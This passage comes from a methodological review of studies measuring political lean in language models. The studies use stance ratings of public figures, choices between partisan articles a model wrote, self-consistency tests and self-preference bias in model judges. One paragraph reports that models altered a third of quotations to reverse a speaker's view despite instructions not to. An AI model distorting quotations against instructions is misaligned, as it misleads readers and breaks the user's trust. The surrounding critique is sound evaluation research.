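The strongest evidence is for an effect of language. Buyl and colleagues placed the models on a scale that summarised their scores. Of the 15 models tested in both English and Chinese, 14 moved in the same direction on this scale when the prompt was in Chinese (*p* = 0.0008). The *p*-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 15 models came from only seven companies and four were versions of Meta's Llama. But the result is believable given which people were described differently. Descriptions of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai were more favourable in English, and those of Deng Xiaoping and Che Guevara were more favourable in Chinese. A few results fit no obvious pattern. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who led al-Qaeda, was also described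 more favourably in English, and the researchers found no good explanation for the difference between languages for Princess Mafalda of Savoy.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion using another method. It covered models' positions on 24 political issues, seven of which were disputes between countries with different languages, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On those seven, the models' positions reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases.

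The effect of the developer's region is harder to isolate. In the 2024 comparison, the non-Western group had only five entries from three companies, and two were the same Emirati model with and without its standard instructions. The 2026 version has more non-Western models, but its regional averages mix languages. The Russian models supported only Russian and English, so half their scores come from Russian prompts, compared with a sixth of Claude's. Some of the apparent outlook of a Russian company may therefore come from writing in Russian. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of region and language.

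The widest regional gap in the study was between models from Arab countries and all the others. The only two models from Arab countries were Jais, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Silma, with 9 billion. The largest Llama model in the study has 405 billion, so a difference in size or quality could explain some of the gap.

Buyl and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of profiles differs most. The main direction accounted for 54.7% of the variation among the 77 pairings. They interpret it as running from progressive pluralism, where Gemini and the German model Teuken lie, to conservative nationalism, where Jais and Silma lie. The next direction accounted for 11.3% and separates a position critical of China from one that favours free markets and a world with several centres of power. These percentages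 are shares of the total variation, so they would be the same if every difference between the models were ten times smaller.

The paper shows the sizes of the effects in its charts, and its text describes them mostly in words. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation". He thinks they could still matter because so many people will use the models. Adjacent labels are 0.25 apart, so a gap of 0.05 between two models on some tag would mean that one description in five had moved by one label.

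The 95% confidence intervals in the charts cover only part of the uncertainty. When Buyl and colleagues compare one American model with the others on a tag, the interval reflects how much the gap varies from one public figure to the next. It can't show whether Google's next model would have the same lean. There is some evidence that the lean persists, because Gemini stood out as progressive in both versions of the study even though the researchers had switched to a newer Gemini in between. The comparisons of individual people are less reliable, because each contrast between Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English rests on at most ten labels, four from one side and six from the other. The list of names is still persuasive because it includes so many Hong Kong politicians, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

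### Whether an open description is closer to ordinary use

Buyl and colleagues chose this method because they consider survey questions unnatural and the answers to them unstable. They argue that a request for a description resembles what a typical user looking for information would type. Such a request doesn't produce a score, and demanding a single label would be nothing like normal use, so they used one prompt to get the description and another to have the model rate it.

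The argument works well for the description, because a person who asks about Varnak would receive text very like the study's, with whatever slant it has. The match isn't perfect. The researchers used programming interfaces or ran the models on their own machines, so the models may have lacked the extra instructions that companies give their public chatbots. All the requests also came from a server in Belgium, and some companies may adjust their models' replies by country.

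The rating only measures what the model wrote about the person. It doesn't resemble anything users do, but it doesn't need to, as long as it matches what readers would find in the text.

Buyl and colleagues write that each score captures a model's position twice, in what it writes and in how it judges the writing. This makes a difference between two models hard to interpret. If one gives Varnak 0.75 and the other 0.5, the first may have written a warmer text, or both may have written the same text and judged it differently. The researchers considered having a single model rate everything, but feared that its own ideology would bias the results. They also decided that having every model rate every description would be too expensive and too complicated to analyse. It would have helped to have all 19 models rate every model's English descriptions of a sample of 200 people, which would have taken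 72,200 ratings, less than a quarter of the number they collected.

### What a warm description shows

A favourable description may reflect the person's life rather than the model's opinions. Every model gave the top rating to its text about Nicholas Winton, who helped rescue Jewish children from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War, and it would be odd to call this ideological. Comparing models on the same person removes much of this problem because the facts of the person's life are the same for every model, though the models may know or mention different facts.

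Those choices may come from the text the model was trained on. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies indicating that government control of the media affects what models write, through their training data. A model that praises a president may be repeating his country's newspapers. This hardly matters to the user, but it matters a great deal for the claim in Buyl and colleagues' title, because a company that trained a model on all the Chinese text it could find, with no political aim, might get a model that writes warmly about Chinese leaders in Chinese.

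Differences between companies working in the same language are better evidence that developers' decisions play a part. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to people who support the United States and Europe, while Baidu's model leaned towards supporters of China and Russia. In English, xAI's Grok rated advocates of national sovereignty and centralised authority more favourably than Gemini did. But Buyl and colleagues compared these leanings with the developers' reputations and did not measure the views of anyone at the companies. The match was also uneven, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came out close to Grok, which few people would have predicted from the three companies' reputations. The study supports the claim that models from different developers portray public figures differently, but it doesn't test the plausible explanation that the portrayals reflect their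 creators' ideology.

Language can also affect the rating itself. Buyl and colleagues suggest that the more positive scores in Chinese might resemble the tendency of East Asian survey respondents to give socially desirable answers. The translation of the labels may matter too. In their published prompts, the end points of the Russian scale use a word that means "extremely" where the English scale has "very". A model might therefore rate a writer "positive" rather than "extremely positive", which would help explain why Russian scores were the lowest. Subtracting averages would not completely remove this effect, because it would mainly affect the scores of the most admired people.

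### Human readers and newer models

*REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on newer models, supplies some of the missing human evidence. It prompted 19 models in Russian about 500 people, places, organisations, groups and events from 12 post-Soviet countries. Most of the models were not in the earlier study, and they were fairly small, at 7 to 27 billion parameters. Two outside assessors, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, scored how favourable each reply was from 0 to 1.

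Fifteen people also rated a sample of 300 replies, with three ratings per reply. The two assessors' average score correlated at 0.845 with the average human score, so language models can evidently judge the favourability of a text fairly well. This is encouraging for stance rating, although these assessors had detailed instructions and were not reading their own work. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.527 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

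The assessors gave 0.90 to a reply about Uzbeks living in Kazakhstan, while the human average was 0.43. Chetvergov and colleagues think the assessors mistook diplomatic language for approval, while the people noticed ambivalence. A model rating its own polite profile of a politician could easily make the same mistake. Two models' accounts of the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia scored 0.20 and 0.05. Those low scores are correct for texts about a disaster, but they are almost no evidence of an opinion.

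The models' average favourability over all 500 subjects varied little, from 0.61 to 0.76. Four Russian-developed models for which the paper lists scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, so they did not stand apart. Chetvergov and colleagues also grouped the models by style of response, and the groups mixed models from different countries. The groups differed mainly in emotional intensity, which was lowest in models that often gave generic, noncommittal answers.

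This is compatible with the earlier finding about developers because the two studies measured different things. A model that praises the Kremlin's allies and criticises its opponents can have the same average as one that does the reverse. Buyl and colleagues removed overall averages to see whom each model favoured. Chetvergov and colleagues also drew their main results from asking the model directly what it thinks and telling it to make its position clear. But they gave every model "Tell me about" requests too, and sorting those replies by the subject's politics and the model's developer would be a much closer test of whether the regional differences of 2024 persist.

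## Having the model choose between opposing articles it wrote

Stance rating requires a model to read the tone of its own text, and diplomatic wording can mislead it. Article choice, another form of self-evaluation, removes that step because the researcher decides in advance which side each article takes. The model writes opposing articles on a subject, later reads them without the instructions that produced them, and picks the one it prefers. Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) tried this on American politics and on economics in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*. They wanted a measure of bias that did not rely on human judges, who may have their own political leanings.

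### Writing the articles and choosing between them

GPT-4o proposed ten political categories and then topics within each that were relevant to American elections. People removed duplicates and checked the balance of themes, leaving 1,000 topics. For economics, Kennedy and colleagues took 1,048 headlines from a public collection of financial news, excluding those only about matters such as share prices and earnings.

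For a topic such as a wealth tax, the model receives separate requests for "a Democratic article" and "a Republican article". A third request, which mentions no party, produces the neutral article. For the economic headlines, the model writes from the perspective of a socialist journalist, then a capitalist one, then with no perspective given. Each model writes two more articles per topic after being told that it is itself a partisan journalist. Each model therefore writes five articles for each of 2,048 topics and headlines, or 10,240 in total. Each article is limited to 512 tokens, roughly 380 English words.

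The next prompt begins, "You will read two articles. Which article do you prefer?" The model must respond strictly with "1" or "2". The software writes the opening of the model's reply, "My preferred article is:", so the model only has to supply the number. The software then takes the most likely answer, as at a temperature of zero. A similar prompt covers three articles. Fewer than 1% of the choices were unusable, and only for a few models.

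That low figure isn't evidence that the models had preferences. The start of the answer is already written, and the easiest way to complete it is with a number, even for a model that would otherwise have said it had no preference. Röttger and colleagues' objection to forced answers on political quizzes also applies here, although the model is choosing a text rather than stating a position.

Kennedy and colleagues shuffled the articles and their numbers because a model may favour whichever article comes first. Shuffling keeps this bias from helping one party, but choices based on position still pull the overall share towards 50%, which understates any real preference. Suppose a model picks article 1 on half the topics regardless of content, and picks the Democratic article on 90% of the rest. Its overall Democratic share will be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%. A model that always picks article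 1 will score about 50% and appear balanced. Showing every pair in both orders and counting how often the model picks the same article would separate the effects of position and content, which the published shares don't do.

### Whether the articles took the assigned side

The method assumes that when the model is asked to write an article from a socialist perspective, the article actually takes that perspective. For a revised version of the paper, Kennedy and colleagues had ten postgraduate researchers read 500 of the economic articles. The researchers read them in sets of three with the same headline and had to label one socialist, one neutral and one capitalist. Words such as "socialism" and "capitalism" were blanked out, so the readers had to judge by tone, values and argument.

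Readers' labels matched the instructions 75% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The match ranged from 87% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 84% for Meta's Llama 3.1 down to 64% for Cohere's Command R and 63% for Google's Gemma 2. Some of these figures are based on only 45 or 50 articles, so small differences between models mean little. Readers didn't think that roughly a quarter of the articles took the side the model had been given, and a model's choice between articles that read alike can't reveal much about which side it favours.

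Nobody made the same check on the political articles. They may have been easier to tell apart, since an article can name the party it supports. The paper describes no masking of party names in the choice step, so the choice was blind only in that the articles carried no labels. If a Republican article opened by praising Republicans, the model could tell which party it supported, and its choice might have been a reaction to the party's name.

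The researchers also gave the models the annotators' guidelines and asked them to find the neutral article in about 167 of these sets. Accuracy ranged from 68% for Command R to 85% for Gemma. The models agreed only moderately with the human readers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 to 0.47, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that matched the human labels 80% of the time on a choice of three would have a kappa of about (0.80 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.70. The accuracy figures therefore probably measure how often the models matched the original instructions, which they did more often than they matched the human labels.

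### The political choices

All seven models date from 2024 and have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the best-known chatbots have. Kennedy and colleagues lacked the resources to run larger ones. The table gives the share of topics on which each model chose each article. The final column, calculated from the three-article results, gives the Democratic share of the choices that went to a party.

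| Model | Two articles: Democratic | Three articles: Democratic | Three articles: Republican | Three articles: neutral | Democratic share of party choices, three articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76% | 44% | 17% | 39% | 72% |
| GLM-4 | 74% | 48% | 15% | 37% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 | 67% | 49% | 12% | 39% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59% | 45% | 21% | 34% | 68% |
| Ministral | 59% | 50% | 22% | 28% | 69% |
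| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 49% | 17% | 34% | 74% |
| Command R | 52% | 35% | 33% | 32% | 51% |

When the only choices were the two party articles, every model chose the Democratic one more often. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that Phi-4's strong lean may come from its training data, much of which OpenAI's GPT models generated, though they did not test this.

Command R's 52% could easily be chance. If a model had no preference, its Democratic share over 1,000 topics would still vary around 50%, and 95% of the time it would fall within

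1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about three percentage points, of an even split. By this calculation 52% is compatible with no lean at all, Llama's 54% is just outside the range, and the other five are far outside it. Command R's choices among three articles are also close to a third each, which is what random picking would produce.

The calculation treats the topics as unrelated, which overstates the precision of the results. GPT-4o wrote all the topics within ten categories, and a model that prefers the Democratic article on one energy topic will probably do so on another. If the 1,000 topics provided only as much information as 250 unrelated ones, the margin of error would double to about six points, and Llama's 54% would also be consistent with an even split. The leans of Phi-4, GLM and Gemma would still exceed that margin.

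These averages are also a poor measure of a model's opinions on the issues where the parties are furthest apart. Infrastructure and technology supplied 120 topics each, while social justice and civil rights supplied 40. A model could choose the Democratic article on most of the road-building topics but split evenly on civil rights, and its total would hardly show the difference.

### Adding a neutral article

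Adding a neutral article as a third option made Llama favor the Democratic article more strongly over the Republican one. Llama chose the Democratic article 54% of the time when those two were the only options. With the neutral article present, it chose the Democratic article 49% of the time and the Republican one 17%, so the Democratic share of the choices that went to either party rose to about 74%. If Llama's lean were a fixed ratio between the parties, the neutral article would have drawn from both in proportion and the share would have stayed at 54%. The change moved Llama from the second most balanced of the seven models to the third most Democratic, ahead of Phi-4, and is too large to be explained by sampling error. The Democratic share also rose by 9 to 13 points for Qwen, Ministral and Gemma.

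Kennedy and colleagues write that political preferences barely shifted when they added the neutral article, which is a fair description of the results for Command R and GLM but not for Llama.

Llama's choices could be consistent despite this change. If it ranks the three articles in a fixed order on each topic, adding the neutral article can take first place from either party's article but can't move either into first place, so neither party's share can rise. Both shares fell in all seven models. In Llama's case, the Democratic share fell by 5 points and the Republican share by 29. Llama may have ranked the neutral article first on many of the topics where it had picked the Republican article over the Democratic one. The 54% measures only how often one party's article beat the other's, not how either would do against a neutral article.

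Another explanation is that Llama may often have chosen an article by its position. If its true Democratic share were 74%, Llama would have to ignore the content in about five out of six pairs for the total to drop to 54%. Such a habit would be very strong and would have to weaken when a third article was added, but only the results for each order could rule it out.

It's also uncertain which question the models were answering. The first version of the paper attributes the three-article results to the fourth prompt in its list, while the revised version attributes the same numbers to the second. In the revised list, the second prompt asks which article the model prefers and the fourth asks which is less biased. If the first version was right, Llama's 54% and 74% come from different questions.

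The revised version is more plausible. On the economic headlines, the models chose the neutral article only 27 to 40% of the time, yet they identified it at least 68% of the time when the researchers asked them to find it. They would hardly have chosen it so rarely if the question had been about bias. The comparison is imperfect because the models had detailed guidelines for only one of the tasks, but it supports the paper's conclusion that a model can recognise a neutral article and still prefer a slanted one.

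### Economics and the models from China

On economics, the models' preferences differed in direction as well as strength. The final column is again calculated, here as the socialist share of the choices that went to one of the two perspectives.

| Model | Two articles: socialist | Three articles: socialist | Three articles: capitalist | Three articles: neutral | Socialist share of non-neutral choices, three articles |
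|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 67% | 35% | 27% | 38% | 56% |
| GLM-4 | 59% | 45% | 28% | 27% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 31% | 29% | 40% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 34% | 33% | 33% | 51% |
| Ministral | 49% | 41% | 32% | 27% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47% | 27% | 39% | 33% | 41% |
| Command R | 45% | 26% | 34% | 40% | 43% |

The sampling margin for 1,048 headlines is again about three points, so the choices of Phi-4 and Ministral are indistinguishable from an even split between the two articles, and Llama's are at the edge of that margin. Command R leaned towards capitalism by slightly more than chance would explain, so the content of the economic articles did affect its answers, even though its political choices looked random.

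Qwen and GLM, the two models that most often chose the socialist article, both come from China. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that this may reflect regional ideology, and they see it as complementing Buyl and colleagues' finding that models portray public figures differently depending on who developed them.

Two models are weak evidence for a claim about a country, and the pattern weakens when the neutral article is available. Qwen's socialist share then falls from 67% to 35%, while its capitalist share falls only from 33% to 27%. Ministral, from the French company Mistral, chose the socialist article more often than Qwen did, at 41%. Perhaps Qwen's neutral articles resembled its socialist ones, so Qwen divided its choices between them. If so, Qwen's ordinary writing would also lean socialist, which would be a more important finding than the choice itself, but establishing this would require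 comparing the articles.

The headlines were also poorly suited to the question. Of the 1,048, 563 were categorised as "miscellaneous" and only 51 concerned politics. A writer asked for a socialist account of an ordinary business story has to invent most of the socialist content. The model's preference for the resulting article may depend more on how well that content fits the headline than on the model's view of who should own industry.

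### Who assigns the side

In the results so far, the user gave the partisan instruction, and the system prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation. Kennedy and colleagues also tried putting the partisanship there. They told the model that it was a Democratic or Republican journalist, or a socialist or capitalist one, and then simply asked for an article. They had in mind a newspaper that might either set up a specialised writing tool or use a general one.

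When the models later chose between articles they had written under these roles, their choices were generally closer to even. GLM and Phi-4 became noticeably more balanced on politics, and GLM and Qwen did on economics. Ministral was the exception on politics, and Command R hardly changed.

The researchers speculate that post-training makes models more sensitive to a slanted request from a user by exposing them to richer and more varied material in users' messages. Another possible explanation is that the articles themselves changed. Journalists of any party are supposed to report the news, so a model playing a Republican journalist might write a more conventional article about a wealth tax than one told to write "a Republican article". If the two journalists' articles were more alike, the shares would move towards 50% even if the model's preferences had stayed the same. Having people label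 a sample of articles from each condition would help decide between the explanations.

Either explanation complicates measuring a model's opinion. Changing how the model got its assignment altered the measured lean, even though the topic, the model and the final question were the same in both conditions.

### "Preferred" and "less biased"

A model may prefer an article because it seems fairer. To look into this, Kennedy and colleagues repeated the choice between two articles, but asked the model which was less biased. The software again began the model's reply.

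On political topics, the models gave fairly similar answers when asked which article they preferred and which they considered less biased. Their answers differed more on economic topics, and the size of the gap varied by model. Qwen and Ministral had the larger gaps.

The similarity on politics makes the Democratic lean harder to interpret. If Phi-4 prefers the Democratic article and also considers it less biased, it could be that it prefers impartial journalism and believes its Republican article is less impartial. That belief might itself be partisan, or it might be correct, since a model told to write "a Republican article" could produce something closer to a campaign leaflet than it does for the Democrats. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge such possibilities but treat them as beyond the scope of their work.

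They credit Command R with the most integrity because it generally preferred the articles it called least biased. But similar overall shares on the two questions would not establish this. A model that picked at random both times would have a Democratic share close to 50% on each question, yet its two answers would pick out the same article on only about half the topics. Command R's political choices look random enough that this is a real possibility. Counting how often the preferred article is also the less biased one, topic by topic, would test this.

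The researchers did not record the model's reasons for its choices. Its answers were limited to ten tokens, enough for little more than a number. Reasons would not have been conclusive, because a model's explanation of its choice may not describe what produced it. But if the model had kept mentioning the Republican article's tone, the researchers could have checked whether tone affected its choices.

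### The missing comparison with direct questions

Kennedy and colleagues never asked the models which party's policies they favoured. Their results therefore can't show whether having a model choose between articles reveals a lean that a direct question would miss, or just finds the same lean with more work. A limited search found no other study that used both methods on the same models and topics.

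Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute. Törnberg and Schimmel also found a lean towards the Democrats when they asked directly, but they used larger models and different questions. Llama 3.1 8B was used both in this experiment and in Triedman and Shmatikov's, which made it answer A or B on disputed issues. Those answers can't be compared with this experiment's results either, because "pro" and "con" on those issues do not correspond to the two American parties.

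*Fair or Framed?* comes closer in one respect, because it measured the political preferences of seven models and then had them write news. It analysed 10,850 articles on 31 topics, with 50 from each model on each topic. The articles leaned left, and neutral ones were rare even when the opinions supplied to the model were balanced. The models also altered 33 to 38% of quotations so that a supporter appeared to express the opposite view, despite instructions not to distort them. These results are evidence of slant in news that a model writes without an assigned side, which article choice does not measure. They don't show whether a model that prefers its Democratic article on a topic would also endorse the Democratic position when asked.

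Even two direct methods can disagree. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The further right a member was, the less the models tended to agree with them (mean correlation −0.77). He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, in four languages and with varying amounts of information. Their votes were more centrist than the questionnaire answers and changed with the language. Two models voted no on 83 to 94% of the proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates, which looks more like caution about change than a preference for either side.

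Article choice and a questionnaire could give different results for reasons other than the indirectness of article choice. A fair comparison would keep everything else the same for each topic. On a wealth tax, for example, the researcher could ask the model which party's position it prefers, then ask it to choose between its two articles on the tax. Both questions would be asked with the options in each order and with the same kind of fixed opening to the reply.

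The analysis would have to compare the methods topic by topic, because two methods can produce the same total while disagreeing on most topics. It would also have to account for chance agreement. If a model picked the Democratic side 76% of the time under each method, and the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still agree on about 64% of topics (0.76² + 0.24²). Only agreement clearly above that level would suggest that the article a model prefers depends on the position it would state when asked directly.

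## What a model's judgement of its own text measures

When Microsoft's Phi-4 chose between its own Democratic and Republican articles, it picked the Democratic one on 76% of the topics. Kennedy and colleagues interpret such a preference as a political leaning. For that to be right, the articles must express the stances the researchers asked for, and the model must recognise those stances when it later reads the articles. The two articles must also be alike in every other way that could affect its choice. Otherwise, a model with no political leaning could reach 76%.

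Stance rating needs fewer assumptions because nobody assigns a side and the model doesn't compare texts. It does assume that the description expresses the model's own attitude to the person and that the model reads that attitude correctly.

### Whether a model stands by what it wrote

Researchers can test a model's writing and reading together by asking it for a text with some property, then asking the same model, in a new prompt, whether the text has that property. A mismatch means one of the two steps went wrong, but it doesn't show which.

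*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure of whether a model's judgements of its own text are consistent with what it generated. In the paper's opening example, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then called "7+8=15" false. If the follow-up question is always "Is this correct?", a model that always says yes gets a perfect score. To prevent this, Li and colleagues asked for right and wrong answers at random in some tasks and shuffled the answer options in others. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time over five tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

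One of their tasks comes close to political self-evaluation. They gave the model a persona, such as an advocate of gun control, and a conflicting assignment, such as writing about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The model had to stay true to the persona. It then read its text and decided which of two personas was more likely to have written it. GPT-4 was consistent in only 52% of cases, compared with 94% when it had to rewrite a sentence in a certain style and then pick out the rewrite. The conflict makes the persona task harder than a plain request for a Republican article, and these models are long obsolete. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that a model which is good at recognising humour is equally good at recognising a political stance.

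A model can fail such tests because continuing a text and answering a question about it are different tasks. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, was most likely to continue "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", yet it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. They compared the probability of writing an answer with the probability of accepting it when asked, over many candidate answers, including ones the model would rarely write. The correlation was 0.76 for questions about categories and 0.58 for questions about whether one word could replace another in a sentence. A model's article on a wealth tax could likewise contain claims that the model would reject if asked about them one at a time.

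The best recent evidence comes from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read questions from five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and named the concept behind each question, such as opportunity cost. It then wrote something involving the question or the concept and judged what it had written. In one test, it had to give a correct answer with a deliberately faulty explanation, and later say whether the answer was right and the explanation wrong. The paper used 12 such tests, with 3,951 instances in all.

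Two of the tests involved multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds less often than on a yes-or-no question. Mancoridis and Hitzig put all the results on one scale with

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance),

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If a model confirms 83% of its texts on a yes-or-no test, its corrected agreement is (0.83 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.66. The table shows the ten yes-or-no tests, averaged over the models. Small mismatches between the columns come from rounding.

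| What the model had to write | How often it later agreed that it had | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | 83% | 0.66 |
| A correct answer with wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | 90% | 0.79 |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |
| A valid example of a concept | 94% | 0.89 |
| An invalid example of a concept | 83% | 0.67 |
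| An example with attributes that it has | 89% | 0.78 |
| An example with at least one attribute that it lacks | 96% | 0.91 |
| A list of valid examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A list of properties that a concept reliably has | 89% | 0.77 |

Most of these figures are high, which supports self-evaluation, but the models did no better than guessing on incomplete reasoning. The completeness of an explanation is a matter of degree, and an article's slant often is too, so a model might have more trouble with a mildly Republican article than with an openly partisan one. Nobody has run this test on political articles with models as recent as these.

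The scores also depend on how readily a model says yes. In all ten tests the consistent answer was "yes", so a model that said yes to everything would have scored a perfect 1. The correction for chance doesn't fix this, because it assumes that a model with no understanding would say yes half the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated consistency from a habit of agreeing. That habit can't explain all the scores, given the result for incomplete reasoning, and at least one model had the opposite habit on some tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed that its lists of true attributes were correct only 39% of the time, but it always agreed that its lists containing a false attribute had one, as one would expect of a model that tends to find fault with lists.

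Inconsistency between repeated runs is less of a problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 instances five times each, and on average 92% of the runs gave the most common verdict for that instance. Ratings of slant seem to be about as stable. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several models rate the neutrality of encyclopaedia articles. In its stability check, 86% of the ratings matched the original label exactly and 94% kept the same direction.

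A stable and consistent judge can still be wrong. In a medical follow-up, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models repeated more of the errors in a set confirmed by physicians, even after accounting for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This pattern held only between models; within a single model, greater consistency about a concept did not predict more errors on it. A similar problem could arise in politics. A model with a crude idea of what Republicans believe could write a crude Republican article and then correctly report that it matches that idea, while a Republican reader might not recognise their own views in it. Only outside readers can detect this kind of error, and in Kennedy and colleagues' study they saw the economic articles but not the political ones.

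### What else can decide the choice

Suppose that the model has written a convincing article for each party and can tell which is which. Its choice can still depend on things other than politics. A simple way to set this out is to write the log-odds of choosing the Democratic article as a sum:

logit Pr(Democratic) = *A* + *Q* + *L* + *S* ± *P*.

*A* is how much more the model agrees with the Democratic article than with the Republican one, and is the only term the researcher wants. *Q* and *L* are the effects of differences in writing quality and length, and *S* is the effect of one article being closer to the model's usual style. *P* is the advantage of coming first, which raises the sum when the Democratic article is first and lowers it when that article is second. Real influences may not add up so neatly, but the sum shows that a single percentage can combine agreement with these other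 effects.

With invented values of 0.2 for *A*, 0.6 for *Q*, 0.2 for *L* and 0.1 for *S*, and no position effect, the total is 1.1 and the model picks the Democratic article 75% of the time. If the model agreed politically with neither side, *A* would be 0, the total would be 0.9 and the model would still pick it 71% of the time.

| Influence | Does shuffling the order remove it? | What else would help |
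|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the article | No, and it shouldn't | – |
| Writing quality | No | Having other models or people judge the same articles |
| Length | No | Cutting both articles to the same length |
| Likeness to the model's usual style | No | Rewriting both articles in one style |
| Position | It stops position from favouring a party, but the share stays too close to 50% | Showing each pair in both orders |

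Shuffling can't remove the effects of quality, length or style because these are properties of the articles themselves. Adding topics doesn't help either. If a model writes a livelier article for the Democrats on every topic, using a thousand topics will only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect.

The order in which two texts appear can strongly affect which one a model picks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. Every pair appeared in both orders. In the 27 sets of choices with a record of which text came first, the model typically picked the same position both times, regardless of the text, in about 40% of pairs. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over those written by people 63% of the time overall, but 83%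 of the time among pairs where it picked the same text in both orders.

Formatting can also affect a model's judgement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared the choices of five models with those of two human readers on 30 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response used markdown to format headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five models chose the formatted response 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the readers did.

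The sample is small and one of the readers was an author of the paper, but the gap is wide enough to be a concern if a model formats its articles for one party differently. Length is harder to correct for because judges differ. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judge models it examined, so a correction that works for one model may be wrong for another. Kennedy and colleagues' cap on article length limits differences in length but doesn't eliminate them.

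### Favouring one's own writing

Self-preference is the best-known bias of models that judge text, and at first sight it should ruin self-evaluation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the score that a judge gives a text as the text's true quality plus the judge's bias towards it. When a model compares its own answer with another model's, the bias applies to one side only and raises the chance that it picks itself. In article choice, the model wrote both articles. If it adds the same bonus *b* to everything it wrote, the difference between the two scores is

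(*Q*_D + *b*) − (*Q*_R + *b*) = *Q*_D − *Q*_R,

where *Q*_D and *Q*_R are the quality of the Democratic and Republican articles. The bonus cancels.

Self-preference cancels out only if it is equal for both articles. Suppose a model usually writes in measured, explanatory prose. Its Democratic article on the wealth tax keeps that style, but its Republican article reads more like a speech. If self-preference comes from familiarity, the Democratic article gets a larger bonus, and the difference appears in the comparison as the style term *S*.

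There is some evidence that familiarity influences a model's choices. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), Wataoka and colleagues showed in 2024 that judges favour easily predicted text by any author, which can look like self-preference. But familiarity explains only part of a choice. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), models chose between answers in different languages, and the correlation between their preferences and the difference in predictability was only about −0.3 to −0.4 (negative because the measure rises as text gets harder to predict). Squaring those figures suggests that predictability accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation in preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing. A chatbot's uniform style is therefore a poor guide to how strongly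 it will favour that style as a judge.

A researcher could check for this directly by computing how predictable each article is to the model without the partisan instruction, then testing whether the model tends to choose the more predictable one.

Estimates of a model's self-preference depend on the baseline. Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict of three outside models as a stand-in for true quality. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by this measure Qwen did not favour itself. Small models showed much more bias. The smallest Qwen, with 0.5 billion parameters, chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion version. Having another model rewrite both sets of answers in one style cut the excess for the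 8-billion Llama from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The panel is an imperfect measure of quality, though, since it agreed with human readers on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

A weak judge may also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell that the answer is bad. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control for this. It takes questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaces that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a different model. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its votes don't depend on who wrote the answer.

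On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%. Subtracting the figure for the stand-ins left 0.3 points. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the same subtraction reduced the figure from 65.4% to 23.3 points, so some real self-preference remained. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The control removed almost all of the effect on one set of mathematics problems but only about two-thirds of it on questions testing truthfulness. Political articles have no answer key, so it would be unwise to assume that the control would remove almost all of the effect there too.

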